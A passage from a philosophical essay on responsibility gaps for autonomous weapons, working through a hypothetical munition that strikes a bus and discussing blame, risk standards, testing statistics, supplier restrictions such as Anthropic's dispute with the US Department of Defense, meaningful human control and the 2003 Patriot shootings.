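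The two options cover every possibility only because the second is so broad. Sparrow can agree that a young child is not a full moral agent and still deny that some adult must be responsible for everything the child does. Robillard therefore also needs to claim that people are responsible whenever the weapon is not. He does so in the 2025 essay, writing that responsibility "would therefore necessarily fall back on" designers, implementers and users. Yet both essays also allow for accidents in which nobody could have foreseen the harm and nobody is responsible.

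This brings Robillard closer to his opponents than he suggests. If careful tests on buses had revealed no problem, he and Matthias could agree that nobody was to blame for the attack, but they would disagree about whether to call it an accident or a responsibility gap. A gap exists only if someone *ought* to be responsible, so they are disputing whether releasing such a weapon is relevantly different from running any other risk that people accept.

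*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) reports that Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare AI to bridges, which sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. Society accepts these collapses as long as engineers keep the risk as low as is technologically feasible, both overall and for each person exposed to it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this comes close to begging the question. Engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but nobody has yet settled what it means for AI. Without an agreed standard for testing target profiles, an army can't show that the attack on the bus was an accident by saying it met the standard.

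Robillard also has a practical worry that designers and commanders who believe in a responsibility gap may feel excused from asking whether they did anything wrong. This is a good reason to be careful about when to use the term, but it is not evidence that gaps never occur. A reader who commented on the 2017 essay objected that even if someone is always responsible in principle, working out who may be so difficult that in practice nobody is. This becomes more likely as more people are involved with a weapon and as engineers take longer to explain its failure.

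Daniel Tigard also denies that technology creates a gap, but for other reasons. *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (Tigard 2020) criticises both the pessimists who want to stop using AI and the optimists who want to bridge the gap, because both assume that it exists. In *Is There A Techno-Responsibility Gap?*, an interview for the podcast Philosophical Disquisitions, he distinguishes attribution, answerability and accountability as three faces of responsibility. In the bus case, the attack may be attributable to the munition, but only people can answer questions about why it was released. Tigard's distinctions show that some forms of responsibility can remain when others are missing, but they do not identify anyone who deserves blame if everyone took proper care.

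### Four gaps, and which of them come from understanding too late

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that people on both sides have treated several problems as one. Matthias and Sparrow write mainly about culpability, which is only one of the things that can be missing. Learning machines are not the only cause either, since large bureaucracies and companies can also produce harm for which no individual is clearly to blame. Their four gaps can all be found in versions of the bus case:

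| Gap | What is missing | An example from the bus case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame, given their intentions, knowledge or control | Everyone took reasonable care, and nobody could have predicted the error |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons and actions to one another | The commander cannot tell the families why the munition attacked the bus |
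| Public accountability | Public officials who can explain their conduct to a body entitled to question them | A parliamentary committee asks how the target profile works, but the contractor keeps it secret |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to carry it out | The designers and the commander each leave it to the other to check for long vehicles |

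When people understand a weapon's failure only afterwards, the most direct result is the gap in moral accountability. For three months, the commander can explain why they released the munition but not why it attacked a bus. The engineers' report then closes most of this gap, unless the software is too opaque for even the engineers to tell which features it relied on.

It also produces a gap in public accountability, but the report may not be enough to close this one. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that public bodies often buy their software from private companies, which may refuse to disclose how it works, and that data from many sources can pass through many organisations. Parliament might therefore still have no explanation long after the engineers have found one.

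A gap in culpability can arise from ignorance before the release that nobody could reasonably have overcome, but not from the engineers' delay, because that comes after the release decision. Such ignorance can easily accompany a long delay, since a weapon that takes three months to understand after an attack may have been just as hard to understand before it. But a long delay can also occur without it. Perhaps the engineers spent most of the three months recovering wreckage, and an afternoon of tests with a bus before the release would have revealed the problem.

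A gap in active responsibility more often causes late understanding than results from it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe soldiers who know they must use a new AI weapon lawfully but lack the training to do so or can't resist pressure from their superiors to use it in a certain way. In such a unit, people might not ask how the munition treats long vehicles until it has destroyed one.

### The Accountability Horizon

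Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, tried to turn the responsibility gap into a mathematical theorem. They model a group of people and AI systems, which they call agents, and give each agent a share of responsibility for each type of outcome. They then propose four axioms that any acceptable division must satisfy:

- **Attributability:** an agent has a share only if it had some causal effect on the outcome.
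- **Foreseeability bound:** an agent's share cannot exceed the probability that it could have assigned to the outcome, given its action and what it knew at the time.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one agent's share reaches some fixed minimum.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to exactly 1.

The theorem says that no division can satisfy all four if the machines are too autonomous and there is a feedback loop between people and machines, in which each influences the other. Tibebu and Shemtaga measure autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. One is the share of the machine's actions that its human supervisor would not have approved. The other measures how far the machine's beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Let *A* be the lowest product among the machines in such loops, and let *n* be the number of agents in the smallest loop. They argue that no agent in the loop can foresee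 certain outcomes with a probability above 1 − *A*, because each has to predict a machine whose workings are partly hidden from it. By the foreseeability bound, this limits the total:

**total responsibility ≤ *n* × (1 − *A*)**

Completeness requires a total of 1, so there is a contradiction whenever *n* × (1 − *A*) is less than 1, which is the same as saying:

***A* > 1 − 1/*n***

The right-hand side is the "Accountability Horizon". It is 0.5 for a loop of two agents, about 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten. An operator who supervises one munition through a video link forms a loop of two with it, so the horizon is 0.5. If the munition scores 0.9 for independent action and 0.8 for independent beliefs, *A* is 0.72, which is above the horizon. The operator and the munition can then each have a share of at most 0.28, which leaves 0.44 that nobody can bear.

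An investigation after the attack would not change these numbers, because the bound depends on what the agents knew when they acted. Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude that audits and oversight boards cannot remove the contradiction. Making the machine more transparent to its supervisor could remove it, but only by lowering the machine's autonomy score.

They tested the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated groups and found no exceptions. As they acknowledge, this shows that the model is consistent with itself, and they have not measured the autonomy of any system in use. For a weapons unit, there are reasons to doubt that the model fits:

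- *The loop.* In the original bus case, the commander releases the munition and has no further contact with it. There is no loop, so the theorem does not apply, however autonomous the munition is. Adding an operator who watches and can abort creates one. The theorem would therefore find no problem with the unsupervised weapon but might find one with the supervised weapon, which is the opposite of what most critics of autonomous weapons would expect.
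- *Influence from outside.* The proof concerns outcomes that only agents inside the loop can affect. But the commander chose the area and the engineers built the target profile, and both choices affected what happened to the bus. If the model counts them as agents, they can take some of the missing 0.44. If it leaves them out, it has excluded two of Sparrow's main candidates before the argument starts.
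- *Stability.* The model requires the agents' reactions to one another to settle into a stable pattern, and it holds the connections between them fixed. An attack may be over in 20 seconds, and an enemy may jam the video link halfway through.

The closest fit is probably a group of munitions that an operator redirects throughout a long mission, although the commander and engineers would still be outside the loop.

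A deeper problem is that the axioms treat responsibility as a fixed quantity to divide up. Blame does not usually work this way. When the *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized, the designers' failure to fit warning lights did not reduce the blame on the crew member who failed to check the doors. The model also assigns shares of responsibility to machines. If *A* were 0.4, the operator could bear at most 0.6, and completeness would require the munition to bear the rest. Sparrow would reject that division, as would the states whose draft text rules out transferring responsibility to machines.

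The foreseeability bound is even harder to accept. Suppose a man loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, fires at a stranger and kills her. He could have predicted her death with a probability of only one in six, so the bound limits his share of the responsibility to a sixth. But completeness requires him to bear all of it, since nobody else was involved. The axioms therefore contradict each other even without a machine or feedback loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga prove that acceptable divisions exist below the horizon, but their proof avoids such cases only by assuming that the agents' probabilities add up to at least 1.

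They do consider weaker axioms. If it is enough to assign half of the responsibility, the horizon for two agents rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the operator and munition in the example fall below it. If it is enough that the group as a whole caused the outcome, the contradiction disappears. Sparrow required only that there be someone whom people could justly hold responsible, whatever the shares added up to. A commander who released a munition for a trivial reason, knowing there was a 5% chance it would kill a busload of civilians, would be an obvious candidate, although the foreseeability bound would limit the commander's share to 0.05.

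## Responsibility for decisions made before the attack

The main reply to the gap argument is that people must answer for the risks they choose to impose, even if they could not have foreseen the particular harm. The commander in the bus case could not have known that the munition would mistake a bus for a launcher at minute 40, but chose to expose everyone in 100 square kilometres to it for two hours. Others had already chosen how to design it, what to test it on and whether to buy it.

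### Control over a risk

Matthias and Sparrow both held that commanders lack control over what an autonomous weapon does. Himmelreich grants that responsibility requires control and argues that commanders have it. On his definition, a commander controls whether an outcome occurs if there is an order such that:

1. if the commander gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations; and
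2. if the commander did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

Suppose a commander orders a reliable weapon to bomb a certain compound at a certain time. Both conditions hold, so the commander controls the bombing of the compound. Now suppose the commander orders it to patrol a large region and attack legitimate targets, with no contact during the mission. The commander doesn't control whether the weapon bombs a particular target, because in some similar situations it would have attacked a different target or none. But the commander does control a broader outcome, in which the weapon goes out and bombs either some target or nothing. Himmelreich calls this a *probabilistic* outcome.

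He points out that three claims cannot all be true:

1. The commander has no control over the attack on this particular target.
2. Responsibility requires control.
3. The commander is responsible for the attack on this particular target.

People who believe in moral luck think someone can be responsible for how things turn out even when that was beyond their control. Himmelreich instead argues that the commander is responsible for taking the risk, not for the particular attack. He thinks that when people talk of responsibility for the attack itself, they can usually be understood to mean responsibility for taking the risk.

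Himmelreich supports this with the case of a killer who has two victims and a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer has no control over which victim dies but is still plainly responsible. Since the killer has bad intentions and the commander may not, he adds the case of a mountain rescue. An injured climber will die without help, and a rescue commander sends out rangers, knowing the attempt is dangerous. The climber and one ranger die. The rescue commander may have done nothing wrong but must still justify the decision.

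These cases show that not knowing who will die is no excuse, but they show less about control. Himmelreich's probabilistic outcome covers everything that might happen after the release, so controlling it is much the same as controlling the release, and Sparrow never denied that the commander controls the release. The commander also has as much control over a one-in-a-million chance of hitting a bus as over the 64% chance in the earlier example. If only one of those releases deserves blame, the reason must be what the commander knew and how much the mission mattered.

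Himmelreich accepts much of this. He writes that blame depends, among other things, on the commander's evidence and the duties of the role. His main conclusion is that a commander who had a real choice must explain why they took the risk, and perhaps apologise to the people it harmed. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) defend a similar duty for people who use AI agents, such as software that manages a researcher's correspondence. This duty, which they call "strict moral answerability", holds regardless of fault because the person had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. A duty like this means that someone has to answer for the bus, but it does not show that anyone deserves blame.

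### Tracing ignorance to an earlier choice

Someone who makes a decision in ignorance may still be to blame for that ignorance. Suppose the army holds a briefing on Monday about the munition's test results, including its trouble with long vehicles. The commander skips it to catch up on paperwork. On Thursday, unaware of the problem, the commander releases the munition over a busy road.

*Tracing* theories hold that people can be responsible for a harm beyond their control if it results from an earlier choice that they did control. An earlier choice that leaves someone ignorant is known as a "benighting action". Himmelreich lists tracing among the other ways to avoid a responsibility gap. He considers the objection that tracing makes commanders only indirectly responsible, and replies that all responsibility is indirect on a tracing theory, so autonomous weapons pose no special problem.

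The commander can be blamed for what happened to the bus because of skipping Monday's briefing only if the commander could have attended, had reason to think the briefing might matter, and would have made a different decision after hearing it. If the briefing covered only battery maintenance, skipping it was a fault but did not contribute to what happened to the bus.

Tracing responsibility back to earlier decisions suits autonomous weapons because people make the important choices before the attack. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) points out that the delay between authorising an autonomous cyber weapon and its attack lets a commander deny knowing specifically what the weapon did. That excuse is much weaker if the commander could have learned more before authorising the weapon.

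Tracing responsibility back to an earlier choice works less well when that choice seemed unimportant. Officers decide every day what to read closely and what to skim, and they can't tell which page will matter in three months. Tracing also applies only to a person's own choices. If the commander attended every briefing but nobody had tested the munition on long vehicles, the commander's ignorance resulted from someone else's choice, perhaps an engineer's decision about which targets to test. The engineer, not the commander, must answer for that decision.

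### An agreed standard of reliability

Blaming people for taking too much risk requires a standard for how much is acceptable. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, adapt one from engineering. They define a system's *tolerance level* as how reliable it must be, given its cost, its value, and who suffers if it fails. For a bridge, this might mean carrying 5-ton vehicles for 100 years at temperatures between −20 and +50 °C.

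If a bridge collapses, responsibility depends on who departed from the standard. A driver who takes an overweight 7-ton truck across is responsible, and so is an engineer who puts too much sand in the concrete, probably along with the inspector who approved it. But if the river rises to a level expected only once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is responsible, because a stronger bridge would have used resources that could do more good elsewhere.

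When a standard allows a product to fail occasionally, a single failure doesn't show whether the product meets it. For example, if an anti-malarial drug is allowed to cause hallucinations in up to one patient in 1,000, one hallucinating patient doesn't show whether the drug is within that limit. Simpson and Müller think the company that sells the drug is responsible for the harm and may owe compensation, but isn't to blame if the drug is valuable overall. Similarly, one attack on a bus doesn't show that the munition is less reliable than it should be.

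For weapons, they divide the duties among three groups. Public authorities must set and enforce the standard, engineers must build to it, and commanders must use the weapon only in the conditions the standard allows. Each group is to blame for deaths that result from its failure to do its part. This partly answers Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's complaint that nobody has settled what reasonable care means for AI. A government that fields the munition without settling this is at fault for the lack of a standard.

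Even if everyone does their part, the weapon may still kill some civilians, and Simpson and Müller accept that nobody would then be blameworthy. They therefore need to explain why the standard can be less than perfect. The civilians never agreed to the risk, and the army uses the weapon partly to keep its own soldiers safe. To explain it, they compare four policies, two of which come from the philosopher James Lenman. Each would help 20 million people who currently face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, which amounts to 40 expected deaths:

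| Policy | Risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F leads to fewer deaths than E, but it is objectionable because it raises a million people's risk fivefold for the sake of everyone else. Policy G is unequal, but it makes everyone safer. Policy H would be fairer than G, but Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons can't provide it, because these weapons remove the risk to one side's soldiers while leaving some risk to the other side's civilians.

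They see autonomous weapons as similar to policy G if the risk to the other side's civilians is lower than it would be with an all-human force and as low as is technologically feasible. They think some weapons would meet these conditions, such as ones that recognise armoured vehicles and artillery by their heat and shape. The munition in the bus case is a weapon of this kind.

But the comparison with policy G holds only if the weapon makes every group of civilians safer. A munition that confuses long vehicles with launchers may be more dangerous for bus passengers even if it is safer for most people. Suppose an all-human force would expose each of 100,000 civilians to a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, for 10 expected deaths. The munition reduces the risk to 1 in 20,000 for the 95,000 who travel by car, but raises it to 1 in 2,500 for the 5,000 who travel by bus. Expected deaths fall to 6.75, but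 the bus passengers' risk quadruples, which makes this a case of policy F. A fair standard would therefore need separate limits for different kinds of civilian vehicle, because an overall average would hide the increased risk to bus passengers.

The total risk to civilians also depends on the number of attacks. If the munition is half as likely as a pilot to hit civilians, but the army attacks three times as often because it no longer risks its pilots, the total risk rises by 50%. Simpson and Müller's condition concerns the total risk from an army's operations, but engineers usually test a weapon one attack at a time.

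### What 300 successful tests show

Suppose the army sets a limit of one wrong strike per 100 attacks. Engineers carry out 300 independent test attacks, and the munition makes no mistakes. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. To find the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with the tests, the engineers set this chance at 5%:

**(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.01**

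They can then state with 95% confidence that the munition fails in no more than about 1% of attacks. If the rate were any higher, fewer than 1 in 20 such test programmes would finish without a failure.

The army now plans a campaign of 60 attacks. If the failure rate is 1%, the chance of at least one wrong strike is:

**1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.45**

A commander who reads these results knows that a perfect test record is compatible with a 45% chance of hitting the wrong target during the campaign. The actual chance may be much lower, because the 1% is an upper limit. If the true rate is 0.01%, the chance is about 0.6%. The commander also doesn't know which attack might go wrong, what the munition might hit, or why. If Himmelreich is right, not knowing these details doesn't excuse the commander from justifying the risk.

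People who decide on many attacks take a greater risk. A commander who releases one munition takes a risk of about 1% at most, while the official who approves all 60 attacks takes a risk of up to 45%. The official might be the only person who considers the campaign as a whole. Reducing the campaign's risk to below 5%, with the same confidence, would take about 3,500 tests without a failure. There may be good reasons not to wait for those tests, for instance if the launchers are firing at a city every night, but the official should be able to explain those reasons.

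The tests must also be independent. If the engineers fly the munition past the same ten vehicles 30 times each, the 300 results may show only how it responds to those ten vehicles.

### Unfamiliar places and unidentified faults

These figures hold only if the attacks resemble the tests. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* recommends asking whether a weapon is reliable for a particular task and user, rather than in general.

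Suppose the engineers ran all 300 tests in a desert where no vehicle carried a long load. Unknown to anyone, the munition misidentifies one in five buses with pipes on the roof as launchers. The army then uses it in a valley with a large building site, where it encounters such a bus in a quarter of its attacks. It will hit a bus in 5% of attacks (0.25 × 0.2), so the chance of at least one wrong strike in 60 attacks is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. The engineers' calculation was correct, but it applied only to the desert conditions they tested.

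A commander who relies on the desert tests in the valley is like the driver of the 7-ton truck. To be to blame, the commander only has to know that the valley has traffic the tests didn't include, not that pipes are a problem. It is much harder to blame a commander who had no way of noticing the change, perhaps because the building site opened the day before the attack or the enemy had begun to disguise launchers as buses. Simpson and Müller themselves expect fighters to learn quickly which camouflage works against a new weapon.

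A defender of the responsibility gap can also point to risks that even a careful person could not have foreseen. Himmelreich doubts that failing to foresee a risk will often excuse commanders. He argues that mistakes are "trivial enough for anyone to foresee", that people should know more when the stakes are higher, and that armies will tell commanders how often a weapon malfunctions in tests.

As with artillery, knowing only that something might go wrong makes a commander answerable but is not enough for blame. Test results add to that knowledge only for mistakes that the tests were able to provoke. Suppose the enemy had secretly stored nerve gas next to a launcher, and the munition correctly hit the launcher and released the gas over a village. No commander could have weighed this particular danger against the value of destroying the launcher, even though anyone could have foreseen that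 something might go wrong. Himmelreich leaves open how improbable an outcome can be and still belong to the risk the commander took.

People can still take precautions against faults they haven't identified. If the commander lets the munition fly for 20 minutes instead of 120, fewer civilian vehicles will pass beneath it, whatever it tends to mistake for a launcher. Choosing an area without a road would keep buses out almost entirely. The philosopher Seumas Miller argues that the unpredictability of self-learning weapons doesn't necessarily rule out using them under restricted conditions. Even if nobody could have known about the pipes, the families can still ask the commander why the area had to include a road.

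If the tests were thorough, the conditions of the attack matched those of the tests, and the attack was important enough to justify the remaining risk, then nobody deserves blame for what happened to the bus. Himmelreich's argument is compatible with such cases, and Simpson and Müller's explicitly allows for them. These replies therefore make the gap in culpability much smaller than Sparrow thought, but they do not close it.

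### Designers, manufacturers and buyers

In the earlier essay, Robillard concluded that there are "no killer robots, just us". In a weapons programme, "us" can mean thousands of people.

Suppose the army asks for a munition that can tell launchers from cars, lorries and buses. A data team collects pictures of buses, all with empty roofs. The test team checks the munition against the army's list, which doesn't mention loads. A procurement official chooses a design that classifies 98 out of 100 vehicles correctly over one that classifies 97 correctly. A technical writer puts "suitable for open terrain" in the manual because the tests took place in a desert. Everyone has done roughly what their job required and could assume that somebody else was thinking about unusual loads.

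The *Herald of Free Enterprise* disaster showed that blame doesn't necessarily shrink as the number of contributors grows. A more useful guide is what each person controlled and what they knew or should have known. The procurement official could not have discovered the problem with pipes but could have asked what the tests had left out. The data team could see that all the roofs were empty, though it may not have known where the army would use the munition. Designers also have a kind of control that commanders lack. They decide in advance part of what a soldier with a rifle would decide on the spot, and every copy of the munition will repeat any mistake they make in the target profile.

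Each person might have made only a small, forgivable mistake even though the programme as a whole went badly wrong. Taylor (2021), in *Who Is Responsible for Killer Robots?*, addresses this problem through group agency, the idea that a group can itself make decisions and answer for them. An army or a company can often do this because it has procedures for gathering information, making decisions and correcting its mistakes. It is less clear whether the whole network of armed forces, officials and contractors behind a weapon can, because nobody makes decisions for it.

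Taylor draws on an argument by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit that people can sometimes hold a group responsible before it has enough agency to deserve it. Parents do this when they hold a child responsible for something whose consequences the child couldn't yet understand, so that the child learns to take responsibility. Taylor thinks holding a group responsible in this way is justified only if it will push the group towards developing agency.

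In the bus case, parliament might hold the army and its contractors jointly responsible for the attack. In response, the army and contractors might create a safety board and require every team to tell the board what the team had not tested. The board could then notice that nobody had tested buses with loads on their roofs.

This is a good reason to hold the group responsible if the aim is to prevent another such attack. It is a weaker answer to Sparrow, who wanted someone people could justly hold responsible for deaths that have already happened. Blaming a group that could not yet control itself is like blaming a child soldier. Although a group can't suffer as a child can, its members can. If a court fines the contractor, the cost may fall on employees who had nothing to do with the munition, while the executives who rushed the tests might welcome a finding that the whole system was at fault.

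In *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, a response to a later paper by Taylor, Wood (2024) holds that some human is almost always responsible for a deployment and everything that follows from it. "Everything" seems too strong if the contractor hid a bad test result from the commander. But individuals and groups can both be responsible. The programme might be at fault because nobody tested loaded buses, and the commander for including a busy road.

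### What suppliers can promise or refuse

A contract can settle some of these responsibilities in advance. The munition's manufacturer can honestly promise what its tests support, such as a failure rate of no more than about 1% in listed conditions, with 95% confidence, but not that the munition will never attack a bus. It can also agree to disclose what it didn't test and to report faults it discovers after delivery. These promises mainly protect the buyer. Peter Asaro, quoted by the Future of Life Institute, points out that the US military could sue a supplier for a bad product, but someone wrongly targeted by a weapon would have no real legal recourse.

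Sparrow thought that if programmers warn a buyer about a weapon's limitations, responsibility passes to whoever decides to use it anyway. This view is too generous to a manufacturer that expects the buyer to ignore the warning. A gun dealer who advises a customer never to point a gun at anyone isn't blameless if he sells him one after hearing that he plans to shoot a neighbour. Such a manufacturer can refuse to sell the weapon, or sell it only for certain uses.

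The American AI company Anthropic tried to restrict uses in this way, and its dispute with the US Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) is still in the courts. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the department. It refused to allow its Claude models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, while the department demanded access for all lawful uses.

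In a February 2026 statement, Anthropic accepted that these weapons might prove critical for national defence, but objected that frontier AI systems, the most advanced ones, were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. It said that it had offered to work with the department to improve their reliability, but that the department had not accepted.

*Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (The Daily Record, 2026) reports the department's view that private companies should not be able to constrain military action. Government lawyers also argued that the restrictions could make the military uncertain about how it could use Claude, and might disable military systems during operations. This concern is serious because soldiers may die if software stops working halfway through a mission.

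In March, the department formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The company challenged both designations, and the courts disagreed. On 27 August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, blocked one of them. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she found the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism, although the department was free to choose its own AI suppliers.

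On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. It held that Anthropic had "manipulated" the product, in the sense the law required, by training Claude not to perform certain tasks. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but thought the law depended on what Anthropic did, whatever its reasons.

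On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. Meanwhile, the department can continue to remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it for department work.

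The case matters for suppliers' responsibility because suppliers have most of their influence before delivery. Lin found that Anthropic had no back door into models running on national security systems, so it could not have stepped in if the department misused one there. It could only train the model, set the terms of use and give warnings. The courts were not deciding whether Claude was reliable enough to control a weapon.

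If the government can exclude a company for insisting on restrictions, other companies have a reason not to ask for any. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former national security officials made a similar point in a brief supporting a rehearing. But there is a democratic argument for leaving these decisions to the government, since voters can remove it, unlike a software company.

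But if the government does make the decision, more of the responsibility for it falls on officials. Anthropic's warning concerned the models of early 2026. Later models may be more reliable, and the department could find out by testing them in the intended weapon and conditions. If officials approved a weapon without those tests and it hit a bus, they could not claim that the risk was unforeseeable, because the supplier had told them about it in writing.

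## Human supervision while the weapon is operating

An army can also have someone watch a weapon after its release and stop it if it goes wrong. In one version of the bus case, an operator has live video and a button to abort the attack. The commander still has to answer for the release, but the operator might also have to answer for what happened at minute 40. Whether that is fair depends on what the screen showed, how long the operator had to judge it, and what the button could still stop.

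### What a supervisor needs

An operator's screen can show the vehicle itself or only the munition's classification of it. If the munition mistakes a bus for a launcher, an operator who can see the bus can recognise the mistake, but one who sees only an icon marked "launcher" has nothing to check the label against and so can't correct it. Even live video may arrive with a red box around the target and a confidence score. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report on drone swarms in disaster response, Longo (2026) points out that software has already filtered, combined and ranked what operators see.

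In the earlier example, the operator needed 13 of the 20 seconds available. Now suppose the same operator is watching six munitions, and two of them turn towards civilian vehicles at the same moment. Dealing with one after the other takes 26 seconds, so the second vehicle is hit even though the operator made no mistake.

It also matters what happens if the operator does nothing. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked with the Patriot air-defence system for more than 35 years, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an autonomous weapon and means that an attack goes ahead if the operator freezes.

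Supervision can greatly reduce the danger if the operator catches most of the munition's mistakes. In the earlier campaign of 60 attacks, an operator who caught nine in ten would cut the chance of at least one wrong strike from 45% to about 6%, while one who caught half would cut it only to about 26%. An official who approves the campaign because a human will be watching therefore needs to know how often people in that position catch mistakes.

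### Tracking and tracing

An army can put a person in front of a screen without giving them any real control. Campaigners and diplomats therefore began to call for *meaningful human control*, and the phrase became popular before anyone had worked out exactly what it required. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two necessary conditions. The weapon's conduct must respond to human reasons (tracking), and others must be able to trace that conduct to a person who understood it (tracing).

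According to a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, people are responsible for an action if it came from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is their own. A phobia can interfere with that response to reasons, as when someone sees that a neighbour needs help outside but cannot leave the house. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory by treating a weapon, its interface and its operators as parts of a single way of deciding.

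*Tracking* requires this whole system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts. Getting the right result once is not enough, because the system must also get it right if the facts are different. They give the example of a program that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was really detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. For the munition, tracking means roughly that:

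1. if the vehicle were a launcher that the commander had good reason to attack, the system would attack it; and
2. if the vehicle were a bus, with or without pipes on its roof, the system would not attack it.

On its own, the munition fails the second test. But if the operator would recognise a loaded bus and abort in time, the munition and operator together might pass. This is the best argument for supervision, since a person can respond to reasons that the software cannot.

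Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't specify whose reasons the system must track. They could be the commander's, the designers' or the legislators'. The reasons don't have to be good, either. A commander who deliberately uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it, which is part of why she is guilty. Baum and colleagues draw on later work that separates immediate reasons from broader plans and values. A munition might track the immediate reason to attack anything shaped like a launcher, but not the commander's broader reason for attacking launchers, which was to protect people.

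*Tracing* requires at least one person, among those who design or use the weapon, who understands or could understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects. Suppose the designers know that the munition can mistake a long vehicle, such as a bus, for a launcher, but think that catching mistakes is the operator's job. The operator accepts the job but believes that the munition never makes this mistake. No one meets both conditions, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven regard a case like this as a responsibility gap.

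People other than the operator can also be responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot whose aircraft has an automatic collision-avoidance system. Before taking off, the pilot should check that the system will allow them to do their duty, or rely on someone else's inspection. A pilot who could have checked but didn't may be responsible for a later collision, much like the commander who skipped Monday's briefing. Designers must make such checks possible. The munition's operator should therefore ask before the mission how late an abort command can be sent and still work, and the designers are at fault if nobody can find out.

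Neither condition requires someone to approve each attack. Peter Asaro and others think a person must always decide shortly before the weapon strikes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagree, because people can also exercise control from a distance through earlier choices. But they reject the legal scholar Mark Roorda's view that following existing NATO targeting procedures is enough. A procedure can require a commander to understand a weapon without ensuring that the commander does. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general would need to consider, including whether the enemy could tamper with the software and whether staff could deactivate the weapon immediately.

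### The difficulty of measuring control

Both conditions are hard to test. A munition that recognises empty buses but not loaded ones tracks the relevant facts to some degree, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open how much reliability is enough. It is also hard to check whether operators truly grasp their own responsibility, since anyone can sign a form saying that they do. American air-defence units have long been required to maintain "positive human control", but in Hawley's experience nobody ever defined the term clearly, and people claimed to meet the requirement with little more than "a warm body" at the control station.

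Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, tried to turn meaningful human control into a number. They give a weapon a score from 0 to 1 on each of five questions, multiply each score by a weight, and add up the results:

| Question | Weight |
|---|---|
| How well do its users understand it? | 0.25 |
| How well can they predict its targets? | 0.25 |
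| Can they override it? | 0.30 |
| How much time do they have to intervene? | 0.10 |
| Can others audit its actions afterwards? | 0.10 |

Nayak and colleagues designed the score for cyber weapons, but it is easily applied to the munition. Suppose the munition scores 1 on everything except time, where it scores 0 because the operator sees the target only at the moment of impact. Its total is 0.90. The pass mark is 0.875 in their main example, where the target most likely to be civilian has an 85% chance of being civilian. The munition would pass even though nobody could stop it. They recognise this problem and also require a minimum score on each question, but the total then adds little to the separate answers. They describe the weights as illustrative, and different weights would give the same weapon a different score.

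An army could measure part of tracking more directly by inserting recordings of buses full of passengers into operators' screens during exercises and counting how many attacks they abort. The abort rate would probably be higher than in real operations, because operators who expect a test are more alert than those five hours into a quiet night.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado as it descended towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an electronic query that a friendly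 aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

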